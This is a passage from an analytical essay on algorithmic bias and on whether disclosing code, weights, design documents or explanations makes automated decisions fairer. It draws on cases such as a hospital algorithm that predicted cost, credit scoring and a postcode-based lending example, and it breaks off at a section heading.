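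A deeper disagreement is over what bias is. Danks and London define it as any deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, legal or moral. A system may have to deviate from one standard to meet another. If a model will decide who gets medical care, and care is now distributed unjustly, the developers might deliberately train it on data that show the distribution they want. The model would be biased as a description of the population, but it may be fairer than an accurate one.

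Processing bias, the remaining category on their list, is usually deliberate as well. A model trained on few examples can fit chance variation instead of a real pattern, so developers often use a method that keeps its estimates from following the data too closely. The estimates are then slightly off on average, but more reliable for new cases. Developers might also deliberately bias an autonomous weapon by building in a rule against firing near a protected historical site. If they know that their sample is skewed, they can skew the method in the opposite direction so that the two biases cancel out.

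Danks and London conclude that "the bare accusation that some algorithm is biased" is uninformative. A bare disclosure is uninformative in much the same way. If a bank revealed that it had given the records of minority borrowers extra weight in training, a regulator could read this as favouritism or as a correction. She would need to know what was wrong with the records to tell which it was.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

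The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. Many of them run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex medical needs, and because places are limited, they use commercial software to decide who needs one most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used.

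The researchers obtained the software's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital, along with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 3% cut-off, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for the White patients.

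The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. This is true, but less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that 17.7% of the patients selected automatically were Black, and that the share would have been 46.5% if the hospital had chosen equally sick patients of both races.

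An accurate account of the weights would not have shown this bias. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions. One had $9,000 of treatment last year, while the other had only $7,200 because she could not get time off work for all her appointments. If the software multiplies last year's costs by 0.9, it predicts $8,100 for the first and $6,480 for the second. With a cut-off of $7,000, only the first gets extra help. The 0.9 is correct if patients' costs do tend to fall by a tenth, and both predictions may well come true. A feature attribution would correctly show the second patient that her low costs had reduced her score. The real software used many more inputs, but it too predicted costs about equally well for both races.

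Publishing selection rates by race would have been misleading. About 12% of the patients in the study were Black, and the software selected them at a higher rate than White patients, so anyone who checked for demographic parity would have concluded that it favoured them. The researchers found the bias only when they compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were, which required medical records as well as the software's output.

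Still, knowing what the software predicted helped a great deal. Obermeyer and colleagues write that outsiders who lack a system's training data, objective and method can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. A design document that named cost as the target would have given anyone who knew about unequal access to care a reason to investigate. Knowing the target also showed what to change. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. On one measure, this removed more than 80% of the bias.

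*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's national check makes it unlikely that the hospital was unusual, but other companies' tools could behave differently.

Later writers disagree on how to classify the error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* lists it as label bias and tells reviewers to ask whether the target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. *Toward equitable digital health* puts it under feature selection, although the problem was in what the software predicted. An auditor who followed the second classification might remove suspicious inputs and leave the target unchanged.

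### Matching disclosures to sources

Suresh and Guttag describe the life cycle of a system as a chain of functions, only one of which is covered by the model's weights. X stands for the facts about people that matter, and Y for the outcome the institution cares about. A function s selects the people whose records go into the training data. Functions r and t replace X and Y with measurable proxies, X′ and Y′. In the hospital case, t replaced medical need with cost. Training produces f, the function the weights cover, which predicts Y′ from X′. Then k computes the test results, and h turns a prediction into a decision about a person.

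Bias can enter through any of the six functions, and historical bias is already present in X and Y before the first of them. The weights describe only the model, f. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations also describe f, but for one person at a time. Someone who has only the weights can find a forbidden input, but needs other disclosures to examine the other steps. Design documents can describe the target, the tests and the intended use. A data description can show where the training records came from, whom they cover and who assigned the labels. Outcomes by group show the combined effect of all the steps, but not which step introduced the bias.

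Suresh and Guttag left out a checklist of remedies because they did not want to suggest that a complete or general set exists. The same caution applies to matching sources of bias with disclosures. The pairings below are for typical cases, and a system can have several of these problems at once.

| Source of bias | Disclosure that would expose it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden input | Weights | Points for citizenship on a scorecard |
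| A proxy | Weights together with outcomes by group | A penalty for certain postcodes, and fewer approvals for the minority that lives there |
| A badly chosen target | Design documents, then outcomes by group | Cost named as the target, and sicker patients in one group at the same score |
| Unfair labels | Data description | Who gave the ratings and on what basis; error rates look normal if the auditor relies on the same ratings |
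| People missing from the records | Data description | The number of records from each group |
| Inputs that are too coarse | Outcomes by group | More capable applicants rejected in one group than in another |
| Accurate records of an unfair world | Outcomes by group | Unequal approval rates, even if the predictions are correct |
| One model for groups that differ, or training that neglects rare cases | Outcomes by group | More errors for the smaller group |
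| Unrepresentative tests | Design documents | The make-up of the test data |
| Use in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose | Design documents together with outcomes by group | A stated purpose that differs from the actual one, and errors in the place where people use the system |
| Misread scores | Outcomes by group | Final decisions that differ between groups at the same score |
| Deliberate masking | None | Weights and outcomes can reveal the proxy, but not why somebody chose it |

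## The case that disclosure reduces unfair outcomes

Supporters of disclosure see it as a remedy for bias because nobody can correct an unfair rule without knowing about it. They disagree about who needs to know. Some want regulators and courts to examine the system, while others want to give the people it rejects an explanation they can use.

### Secret scores

American lenders have relied for decades on credit scores, three-digit numbers that estimate how likely someone is to repay. A 1970 law lets people inspect the records behind their scores and demand corrections. It does not require the credit bureaus to reveal how they turn a record into a score, which they guard as a trade secret. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argue that this secrecy keeps faults in the scores from being corrected. A borrower can learn four "key factors", such as having too many revolving accounts,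 but not how much each one counted. She can't learn whether using 25% of her credit limit is better or worse for her score than using 15%.

Outsiders have occasionally seen signs of problems in credit scoring. In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus, which suggests many of the scores were arbitrary. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against a card company that had cut people's credit for using their cards to pay for things like personal counselling. The company had not told its customers that it scored them this way.

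Citron and Pasquale suspect that secrecy also hides unfairness between groups. For example, a model might penalise migratory work, which is a proxy for race if most migratory workers belong to racial minorities. Late payments that result from discrimination can also enter the next model as neutral evidence that someone is unreliable.

Citron and Pasquale's best example of a correction is a lawsuit against the insurer Allstate. The plaintiffs said that its credit scoring had led to discrimination against about five million African-American and Hispanic customers. Allstate agreed to a multi-million-dollar settlement and let the plaintiffs' experts criticise and refine its future models. Outsiders could thus see the models and had some power to change them. Citron and Pasquale do not say whether customers were treated more fairly afterwards.

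They would give the FTC the data, the source code and the programmers' notes, and have it test each system on hypothetical cases to look for patterns tied to race, sex or nationality. Individuals could see all the data about themselves, along with an audit trail of the inferences behind their scores, so they could challenge mistakes. Ideally, the public would also see the logic.

Citron and Pasquale also propose a credit score simulator. A woman with an overdue bill could check whether leaving it unpaid for another month would lower her score by 5 points or 100, and then decide whether an expensive payday loan was worth it. This would help her manage her score, but it would not correct an unfair scoring rule.

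The usual objections to disclosure are that people would game a published formula and that companies would lose their reason to innovate. Citron and Pasquale concede part of the first: if everyone knew that four credit accounts was the ideal number, desperate borrowers would arrange to have four, and the number would become a poor predictor. But they think the facts behind a credit score are much harder to fake than the links that raise a website in search results. Lenders would still want to avoid defaults, which is reason enough to keep improving the models. Neither objection applies to showing the system to a regulator or neutral expert who must keep it confidential.

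### Questioning a person and inspecting an algorithm

An algorithm whose workings are disclosed may be easier to question than the person it replaces. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about American discrimination law, where the hard part is often proving why somebody made a decision. For example, it is illegal for a firm to prefer white salespeople because its customers buy more from them, but a manager can deny doing so and may not know how much race influenced him.

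Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity* describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés that were identical except for the names. Those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The experiment revealed the bias across many employers but could not show what any one of them was thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each résumé, and nobody can later examine what happened in that time.

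A learned model can leave better records. Kleinberg and colleagues separate two programs that people tend to treat as one. The screener, which in Dana's case is the bank's formula, scores each applicant. The trainer produces the screener from past records, and it set the formula's weights of 4, 30 and 10. Once people have chosen the outcome to predict, the inputs to offer and the training procedure, including which past cases to learn from, the trainer produces the screener more or less mechanically. Kleinberg and colleagues show that one can divide any discrimination in the scores into contributions from those three choices. A gap between groups can also remain because their circumstances already differed.

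An investigator needs records of the choices made in building the system and a chance to run it. The code alone is not enough, because only running the program shows what it will do. She can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes. She can repeat the training on the same records, and if her version predicts much better than the firm's, the firm may have weakened its own on purpose. She can also run the trainer on invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive ones. If the resulting model still prefers white applicants, she has reason to suspect that someone has hidden something in the trainer.

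The records also make it harder for a firm to excuse a biased model. Suppose a firm trains its model to predict punctuality, knowing that this will favour men, and then says it values punctuality most. Years of performance reviews and promotions may show that it never cared about punctuality before. If the firm argues that it needs the model for business reasons, the investigator can calculate how much predicted performance the firm would lose by narrowing the gap between men and women.

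Kleinberg and colleagues think regulators who can check these choices might even let some models use race. If teachers write weaker recommendations for Black pupils than for equally able white ones, a model needs data on the pupils' race to learn that the recommendations understate how well the Black pupils will do at university.

All this depends on firms keeping the records and opening them to investigators. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require both, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), a later paper by the same four researchers, acknowledges that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, change so fast that companies may not store enough information to reconstruct them. Public agencies often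 buy their software from firms that refuse to reveal how it works. Storage would cost money, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress made firms record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

Their argument supports some kinds of disclosure much better than others. They would disclose the design choices, the training data and the system itself to someone with the skill to experiment on it, and much of that person's work would be an outcome audit. Letters to rejected applicants play almost no part in the argument. The hospital software that predicted cost is a good example for them, because a record of what it was built to predict would have led an investigator to the problem. But easier proof makes decisions fairer only if somebody brings a case and the law forbids what they find.

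### Explanations that people can act on

Other supporters of disclosure base their case on the interests of the people affected. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) describes a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C., introduced to rate its teachers, partly to decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the results. Vredenburgh argues that people in this position lose the ability to engage in "informed self-advocacy", by which she means having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected. This ability matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.

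Part of Vredenburgh's argument concerns what institutions owe people regardless of outcomes, and other philosophers dispute it. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. But Vredenburgh's point about correcting unfairness is also a claim about outcomes, since it implies that institutions will correct more unfair decisions if they explain them.

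Vredenburgh supports her argument with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 without success. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the EEOC. Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is not enough for most applicants, even though Behm never got an explanation, because most do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure, so she needs to know both the rule and the reason for it.

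A simple explanation may leave out what matters, and a full one may be useless to anyone without training. Vredenburgh proposes a compromise: a general description of the rules, with free expert help in using it. An Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits shows how little detail may be necessary. It divided each person's yearly income evenly among the fortnights of the year.

Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. The system averages her income over the year, so its records show her earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she claimed benefits. The same error affects many people with seasonal or irregular work. She could spot the error from a one-sentence description of the rule, without seeing the code or an account of how the system handled her case.

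Wachter and colleagues think that people can contest a decision without knowing the rule behind it. A counterfactual explanation tells Dana which facts the decision depended on, so she can correct any that are false. It can also show her that the decision depended on a fact that is true but irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that Capricorns are more trustworthy. If a lender believed this, Dana could find out from a letter saying that she would have got the loan if she had been born in early January. Wachter and colleagues want people to receive such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when the decisions are only partly automated.

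Their other practical aim, helping people get a better result next time, is less closely related to fairness. If Dana raises her income by £15,000, she will get the loan, but the formula will treat the next applicant from her postcode as it treated her. An applicant with the same income and payment record who lives where the default rate is 8% scores 340 and needs to earn only £5,000 more. If minority applicants more often live in postcodes like Dana's, the advice is harder for them to follow. Deck and colleagues note that the usual measures of fairness miss this kind of gap.

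### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

Researchers who develop explanation methods sometimes promise much more. After reviewing the field, Baker and Xiang (2023) conclude in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* that explainability is the foundation of responsible AI and can help ensure fairness, privacy and security.

Deck and colleagues gathered 175 articles in a search that began in September 2022 and grouped the promises they found into seven claims. Three concern formal fairness, meaning mathematical criteria such as demographic parity. The right-hand column applies each claim to Dana's bank.

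| Explanations are said to… | What would improve | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness, of no particular kind | Unclear | The bank explains its scores, so they must be fair |
| Let people report on formal fairness | Knowledge | A regulator checks whether the formula uses race |
| Let people analyse the sources of formal unfairness | Knowledge | The regulator traces unequal approval rates to the postcode penalty |
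| Let people reduce formal unfairness | Outcomes | The developers remove the penalty and the gap narrows |
| Inform people's own judgement of fairness | Knowledge | Dana considers whether her address should count |
| Improve people's perceptions of fairness | Perceptions | Dana feels better about the refusal |
| Let people put their own idea of fairness into practice | Outcomes | The loan officer thinks the penalty unfair and approves the loan |

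Only two of the claims are predictions that decisions will change. The first claim is too vague to test, and Deck and colleagues easily find counterexamples. A bank can show that its approval rates are equal without explaining anything, and people can understand a formula perfectly and still think it unfair.

Making a system seem fairer may even work against fairness, because a persuasive letter could stop Dana from complaining about a penalty she has good reason to contest. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people trust a model more and see it as fairer, even when the scenario presented it as unfair. They suggest that explanations should help people see a system as fair only when it is.

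### Four conditions for disclosure to work

Together, these arguments describe a chain of causes. Process disclosure makes outcomes fairer if:

1. the account contains information about the unfairness;
2. the account is true to the system;
3. the people who receive it judge better for having it;
4. someone able to change the system does so.

A letter that mentions only Dana's income fails the first condition, and Deck and colleagues doubt that even a full list of feature attributions would reveal unfairness between groups. The second is easy to meet for the bank's three-input formula, but an explanation of a more complex model may be inaccurate, which is why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models instead. The loan officer might draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. Finally, the bank might understand the problem but keep the formula because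 it is profitable.

Disclosure reduces unfair outcomes in this way only if all four conditions hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41% of cases (0.8⁴). These figures are illustrative, and the following sections test the conditions against the evidence.

Disclosure may also prevent unfair outcomes before anyone reads what is disclosed. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to deter when it is easier to detect, so a bank that expects an inspection might drop an unfair penalty in advance. This still depends on the four conditions, because the bank has little reason to drop the penalty unless it thinks an inspector would find it and force a change.

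Different recipients may satisfy different conditions. Dana knows whether the facts about her are right, but she cannot change the formula. The loan officer can overrule individual refusals. The developers can change the formula but may not know that it is unfair. A regulator with the records, skilled staff and legal powers could satisfy every condition if it chose to investigate. Otherwise the information has to pass from one person to another, as it did when Behm's friend told him about his score and his father took the matter to the EEOC.

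## The case against relying on disclosure

Critics of disclosure argue that telling people how a system works does little to make its decisions fairer, and that regulators would do better to check the decisions themselves. Few of these critics want biased systems to stay secret.

### Publishing the code

Publishing a program's source code is the most obvious form of disclosure. According to *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), it is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

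Disclosing a system's code is not a sufficient remedy for bias, because reading a program is a poor way to find out what it will do. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Even the best commercial tools for finding such flaws missed it. Some systems also change too fast for publication to help. If a model adjusts its weights after every decision, any published version is out of date after the next decision.

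Disclosing code also doesn't show whether a lottery was run honestly. The United States gives out some of its visas at random. Suppose the software assigns each applicant a random number and the lowest numbers win. Anyone who read the code would find it fair, but a corrupt official could run it thousands of times in a few minutes and keep a result in which a friend won, without changing the published code.

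These objections are to publishing only the code. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that testers who can see inside a system learn more than those who see only its inputs and outputs. Kleinberg and colleagues, who favour disclosure, also ask for more than code.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Disclosing the code is often unnecessary because an institution can prove some things about a rule without revealing it. The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope.

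Suppose Dana's bank wants to show that it scores everyone with the same formula, but also wants to keep the formula secret. Before any applications arrive, it puts the formula and a long random number, the key, through a standard scrambling calculation called a hash:

commitment = hash(formula, key)

The result is a short string of characters, which the bank prints in a newspaper. Nobody can work back from the string to the formula. The bank also can't switch formulas later. Changing a single weight from −10 to −9 would give a different string, and finding a second formula and key that produce the original string is not feasible.

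When Dana applies, the bank makes two more commitments, sealing the facts about her in a second envelope and its decision in a third. It then gives her a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without opening any envelope, that the formula in the first, applied to the facts in the second, gives the decision in the third. In a simple version, a sceptic sets the bank a series of random challenges about the sealed values. If a cheating bank had an even chance of passing each one, its chance of passing 20 in a row would be less than one in a million. If Dana sues, a court can order the bank to open the envelopes.

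If every applicant's proof refers to the same original commitment, the bank must have used one rule for all of them. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. The visa lottery can have it too, if officials commit to the program in advance and draw its random numbers from a public source they do not control. Rerunning the program with those numbers would then produce the same winners.

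Procedural regularity does not make a rule fair, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. The Dutch tax office could have proved that it applied its points for citizenship to every family in the same way. A zero-knowledge proof can also establish some facts about the rule itself, for instance that an applicant's score would have been the same if her sex had been different. Dana's bank would pass that test, and a similar one for race, because its formula uses neither sex nor race, but the postcode penalty would still fall mostly on one minority. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, points out in reply to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes.

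### Information without power

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, dispute the assumption, often made in calls for transparency, that people who can see how a system works can also control it. They list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. One is that disclosure may be disconnected from power, so that people work to find and interpret the information, only to learn that they can change nothing. Even if Dana knows that the bank deducted 70 points for her postcode, it might go on doing so.

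*Transparent to whom?* (2018) concludes that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience for what it discloses. Laws that give citizens access to government records do not guarantee such an audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* finds that open-government rules fall short of their goals when the government uses algorithms.

But power is not much use without information. In 2017 the Dutch regulator could already fine the tax office, but it could not act against a use of nationality that the office had denied. Ananny and Crawford's argument is better read as a reason to give disclosures to people with authority than as a reason to withhold them.

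The case against relying on disclosure is strongest for explanations sent to individuals. Edwards and Veale (2017) warn of a "transparency fallacy" in *Slave to the Algorithm?* and compare it with consent on the internet. Websites ask visitors to accept a privacy policy that hardly anyone reads and nobody can negotiate, and ticking the box then legitimises whatever the company does with their data. A right to an explanation could work the same way. It leaves the people harmed to notice the problem, ask for the explanation, understand it and challenge the decision, though most of them lack the time, money and expertise. If 1,000 people lose loans to the same unfair penalty and 50 of them complain successfully, the other 950 still have no loan unless the bank also changes the rule.

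Edwards and Veale add that explanations may fail the people who ask for them. Someone who finds a decision about them strange is probably an unusual case, and explanations that simplify a complex model tend to fit typical cases best. They call this only a worry, because nobody had studied it.

Still, only the person affected can spot some errors, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer. Edwards and Veale would keep explanations but want more use of other tools in European data protection law, such as impact assessments and certification, which do not depend on each person defending herself.

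### Rules that people can read but not judge

Another objection applies even when the audience has both skill and power. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that are often confused. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too many and too entangled for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, disputes how deep the first problem is, arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. But making a model's rules possible to follow would still not show people why those rules should hold.

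One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could turn this into a hiring rule that gives applicants ten points for using such a browser. Any applicant could easily understand the rule, but she could not tell whether it was fair, because nobody knows why the pattern exists. Choosing a browser might be a sign of initiative or a proxy for age, or the pattern might be a coincidence.

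Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually judge a disclosed rule by whether they can tell a sensible story about it. Sometimes this works well. Researchers who built a model to predict deaths from pneumonia noticed that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Any doctor would see that something was wrong. Asthma patients in the records had survived more often because they went to hospital sooner and were treated faster, so a hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would have endangered people with asthma.

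Suppose the model had instead linked skin cancer to lower risk. A doctor would have no explanation for that link and could not say whether it was an error or a discovery. Intuition also leads people to invent reasons for coincidences and dismiss real patterns that surprise them.

An institution therefore needs a policy for strange patterns. It can keep them unless they are obviously wrong, which risks keeping an unfair proxy. Or it can drop them unless someone can justify them, as Kim has proposed for patterns that disadvantage a protected group. The second policy gives up some accuracy, because much of the value of learned models lies in finding patterns people would not have guessed.

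Selbst and Barocas want institutions to document the choices behind a rule by recording the aims and constraints they started with, how these shaped the model, and how staff use its output. A model's weights alone do not show how a lender uses its predictions. Two lenders might have identical formulas for predicting default, but one might use the predictions to decide which borderline applications deserve a second look from a loan officer, while the other uses them to find poor borrowers who will accept an exorbitant interest rate.

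This is an argument against disclosing only the rule. The remedy is a form of process disclosure, which would have helped with the hospital software that predicted cost. But recording the bank's reasons does not make them good, and somebody still has to decide whether they justify the effect on applicants.

### Gaming

Disclosure can also make a system less accurate. Tax authorities look for signs on a return that often go with evasion. If they published these signs, evaders would avoid them and be harder to find.

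The same could happen to the credit accounts that worried Citron and Pasquale. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants who would repay and 100 who would default, and that 80 of the first group and 20 of the second have exactly four accounts. Then 80% of the people with four accounts would repay. If the bank publishes its rule favoring four accounts, and 40 more of the likely defaulters arrange to have four, that share falls to 80 of 140, or 57%, and the rule predicts repayment much less well.

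Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) analyse such contests as a series of moves by applicants and countermoves by institutions. The contest can be unfair as well as wasteful. They point out that some groups are less willing or able to game a system than others, so both the gaming and the countermoves can affect groups differently. If the people who learn the four-account trick are mostly those who can afford a financial adviser, publishing it widens the gap between them and everyone else. Secrecy would not necessarily close that gap, since advisers may work out the rule anyway.

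Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that people can game decision-making algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Applicants can game an input only if they can change it and the change makes it a worse guide to what the institution wants to know. A loan applicant cannot change her neighbours' default rate. If she starts paying her bills on time because she has heard that it matters, she becomes a better borrower, which does the bank no harm.

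Edwards and Veale make a similar point about prisoners, who might behave well or take courses to improve their parole scores. That counts as gaming only if good behaviour and education don't benefit them. They also doubt that secrecy protects important systems for long. People with enough money can sometimes reconstruct a model by sending it many queries, so secrecy may hide the rules only from those who can't afford to do this.

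In 2023, Qiaochu Wang and colleagues published a mathematical model in which disclosure can help or hurt the decision-maker. It compares a firm that hides its algorithm with one that reveals it to applicants who respond in their own interest. Some of the algorithm's inputs are causal, meaning that improving them makes the applicant more valuable to the firm, as job training might. Others are only correlated with value. When the firm reveals its algorithm, weaker applicants match stronger ones on the correlated inputs until those inputs no longer separate the two groups. The firm then has to rely more on the causal inputs, which gives stronger applicants a reason to improve them. The firm gains under a broad set of conditions, and its predictions can even become more accurate, but it loses under others. Applicants are not always better off, since improving the causal inputs takes effort.

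Whether gaming is bad depends partly on whether the rule deserves to be followed. In *The right to game AI-systems*, van den Boom argues that gaming can be a legitimate way to contest a system in insurance, health and welfare. If a Dutch parent had been able to avoid the fraud checks by leaving out her nationality, doing so would have defeated the model's purpose, but few people would now blame her.

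### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have another reason to resist disclosure. Selbst and Barocas note that the law protects a trade secret only as long as its owner restricts access to it, so a bank that published its formula would lose the protection. Confidential inspection by a regulator would avoid this, and counterfactual explanations largely would too.

Privacy limits what an institution can reveal about its training data. Some explanations show an applicant the past cases most like hers, and with enough detail they could identify a neighbour who defaulted. An attacker can also recover individual training records from certain models by querying them. Kroll and colleagues add that laws on medical and financial data may forbid disclosure altogether. These concerns don't apply to the rule in Dana's case, because its three weights and cut-off reveal nothing about any particular borrower.

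### Whether machines face a double standard

Some critics think it is unfair to demand explanations from the developers of algorithms that nobody demands from human decision-makers. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that some proposals set an unrealistically high standard for algorithms, perhaps because their supporters overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge who explains a sentence gives reasons based on what she believed and was trying to achieve. She does not describe what happened in her brain, and she may not know what really moved her. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithmic decisions should come with the same kind of reasons, and that people usually don't need an account of a system's inner workings.

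*Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, opposes subjecting algorithms to broad transparency requirements that nobody would impose on people. It quotes an investor's remark that human intelligence "always has been" a black box. For important decisions by complex algorithms, it suggests analysing errors or proving procedural regularity instead.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in 2022, though only for certain situations. People can rely on each other's ordinary reasons partly because they know roughly how people go wrong. Machines can go wrong in ways that such reasons hide. Selbst and Barocas, making a different point, describe a program trained to tell wolves from huskies that was actually checking for snow in the background. People accept explanations like "It mistook the dog for a wolf" from each other, but here that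 explanation would have concealed the fault.

There are also practical reasons to hold an algorithm to a higher standard than a person. It is easier to test than a manager's memory, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue, and one model may decide millions of cases. The comparison with people is a good argument against banning every model that nobody can fully explain, particularly if the alternative is a more prejudiced loan officer, but it hardly justifies failing to keep records that would cost little.

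### Testing outcomes instead

If the aim is fairer decisions, regulators could rely on outcome audits, limit the gap in outcomes between groups, and let the bank work out how to meet that limit. This would cover models that nobody can explain, and the bank could keep its formula secret. Applicants would not have to detect unfairness themselves.

For a 1991 study of car dealers, Ian Ayres sent testers to bargain for new cars using the same strategy. Women and members of minorities got worse prices than white men. Customers and dealers haggled openly, but watching a single negotiation would not have revealed the discrimination, which became visible only when Ayres compared the prices.

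American law may make it hard to act on audit results. In 2009, in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because its results differed by race. Kim reports that Kroll and colleagues think the ruling could be an obstacle to correcting an algorithm after an audit. Kim still thinks auditing should remain an important part of the response to bias. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule has since made the legal position less certain.

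Tests also cover only the cases that somebody tries. A system with 40 yes-or-no inputs can receive about 1.1 trillion different applications, which would take an auditor some 3,000 years to test at a million a day. Kroll and colleagues warn that a system may treat an untested case quite differently from one that closely resembles it. Comparing the decisions a bank has already made avoids part of this problem because it covers the applications people actually send, but it needs data on protected attributes that the bank may not have or may not be allowed to keep.

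The greatest weakness is that people can see a gap in outcomes without being able to tell what caused it. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names associated with different racial groups on two websites that carried Google's advertisements. On one of them, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. As Edwards and Veale recount, Sweeney could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or society was at fault. The advertiser might have chosen the names, which would call for a change in its instructions, or Google's software might have learned which advertisements people clicked on, which would call for a change in how the software learns.

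A lending regulator could not tell from approval rates alone how a bank should reduce a disparity. Suppose two banks each approve 60% of majority applicants and 42% of minority applicants. One deducts points for certain postcodes and would narrow the gap by dropping the penalty. The other ignores postcodes, but its records leave out rent payments, so reliable tenants, many of them from the minority, look like untested borrowers. That bank would have to collect more information, because deleting an input would not help these tenants. The regulator has to look at both banks' formulas and records to find out which remedy each one needs.

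## Whether an explanation can show that a group is treated unfairly

An explanation can help to correct unfairness only if it contains information about it. The number that a feature attribution gives to race or sex can be zero when the groups fare very differently, and large when they fare equally well. It is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a system treats one group worse than another, even though it is the obvious number to check.

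### A lender that never sees race

Suppose a lender approves everyone who lives in one postcode area and refuses everyone else. It has 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups, and it doesn't know which group anyone belongs to. In the first group, 700 applicants live in the area, compared with 400 in the second. The lender therefore approves 70% of one group and 40% of the other, a ratio of 0.57, which is well below four-fifths.

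The attribution to race is zero for every applicant because changing an applicant's race would never change the decision. The lender approves 55% of applicants overall, so the attribution is +45 percentage points for living in the area and −55 for living elsewhere. All 2,000 explanations are correct, but nobody could find the racial gap in approvals from them without also knowing each applicant's race.

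An institution that deletes race from its data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, can have a model that shows zero attribution to race but still produces unequal results. The approach has a legal motive. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of discrimination in American law. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute or a proxy for it to make decisions, and disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral process has unequal results. A zero attribution to race is evidence that a lender does not use race openly, but it is not evidence about the results.

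Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, nevertheless proposed testing for demographic parity by checking whether the average absolute attribution to the protected attribute is close to zero. They tried this on COMPAS data. Since they had no access to the program, they trained a substitute with race among its inputs. The average was 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled the defendants' races at random, and they took this as a violation of parity. Their test can detect a model that uses race directly, but the postcode lender would pass it.

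The same thing happens with real data. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The average attribution to race was 0.010, against 0.891 for years of education, yet the parity ratio between racial groups was 0.564, almost the same as the invented lender's. They measured this on only 500 people, and a different model might have given a different ratio.

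In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) retrained a model on the same census data until sex, a protected attribute, had no direct effect on its output. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98% of people. The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points, because the new model relied more on marital status and household relationship.

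### Equal approval rates with a large attribution

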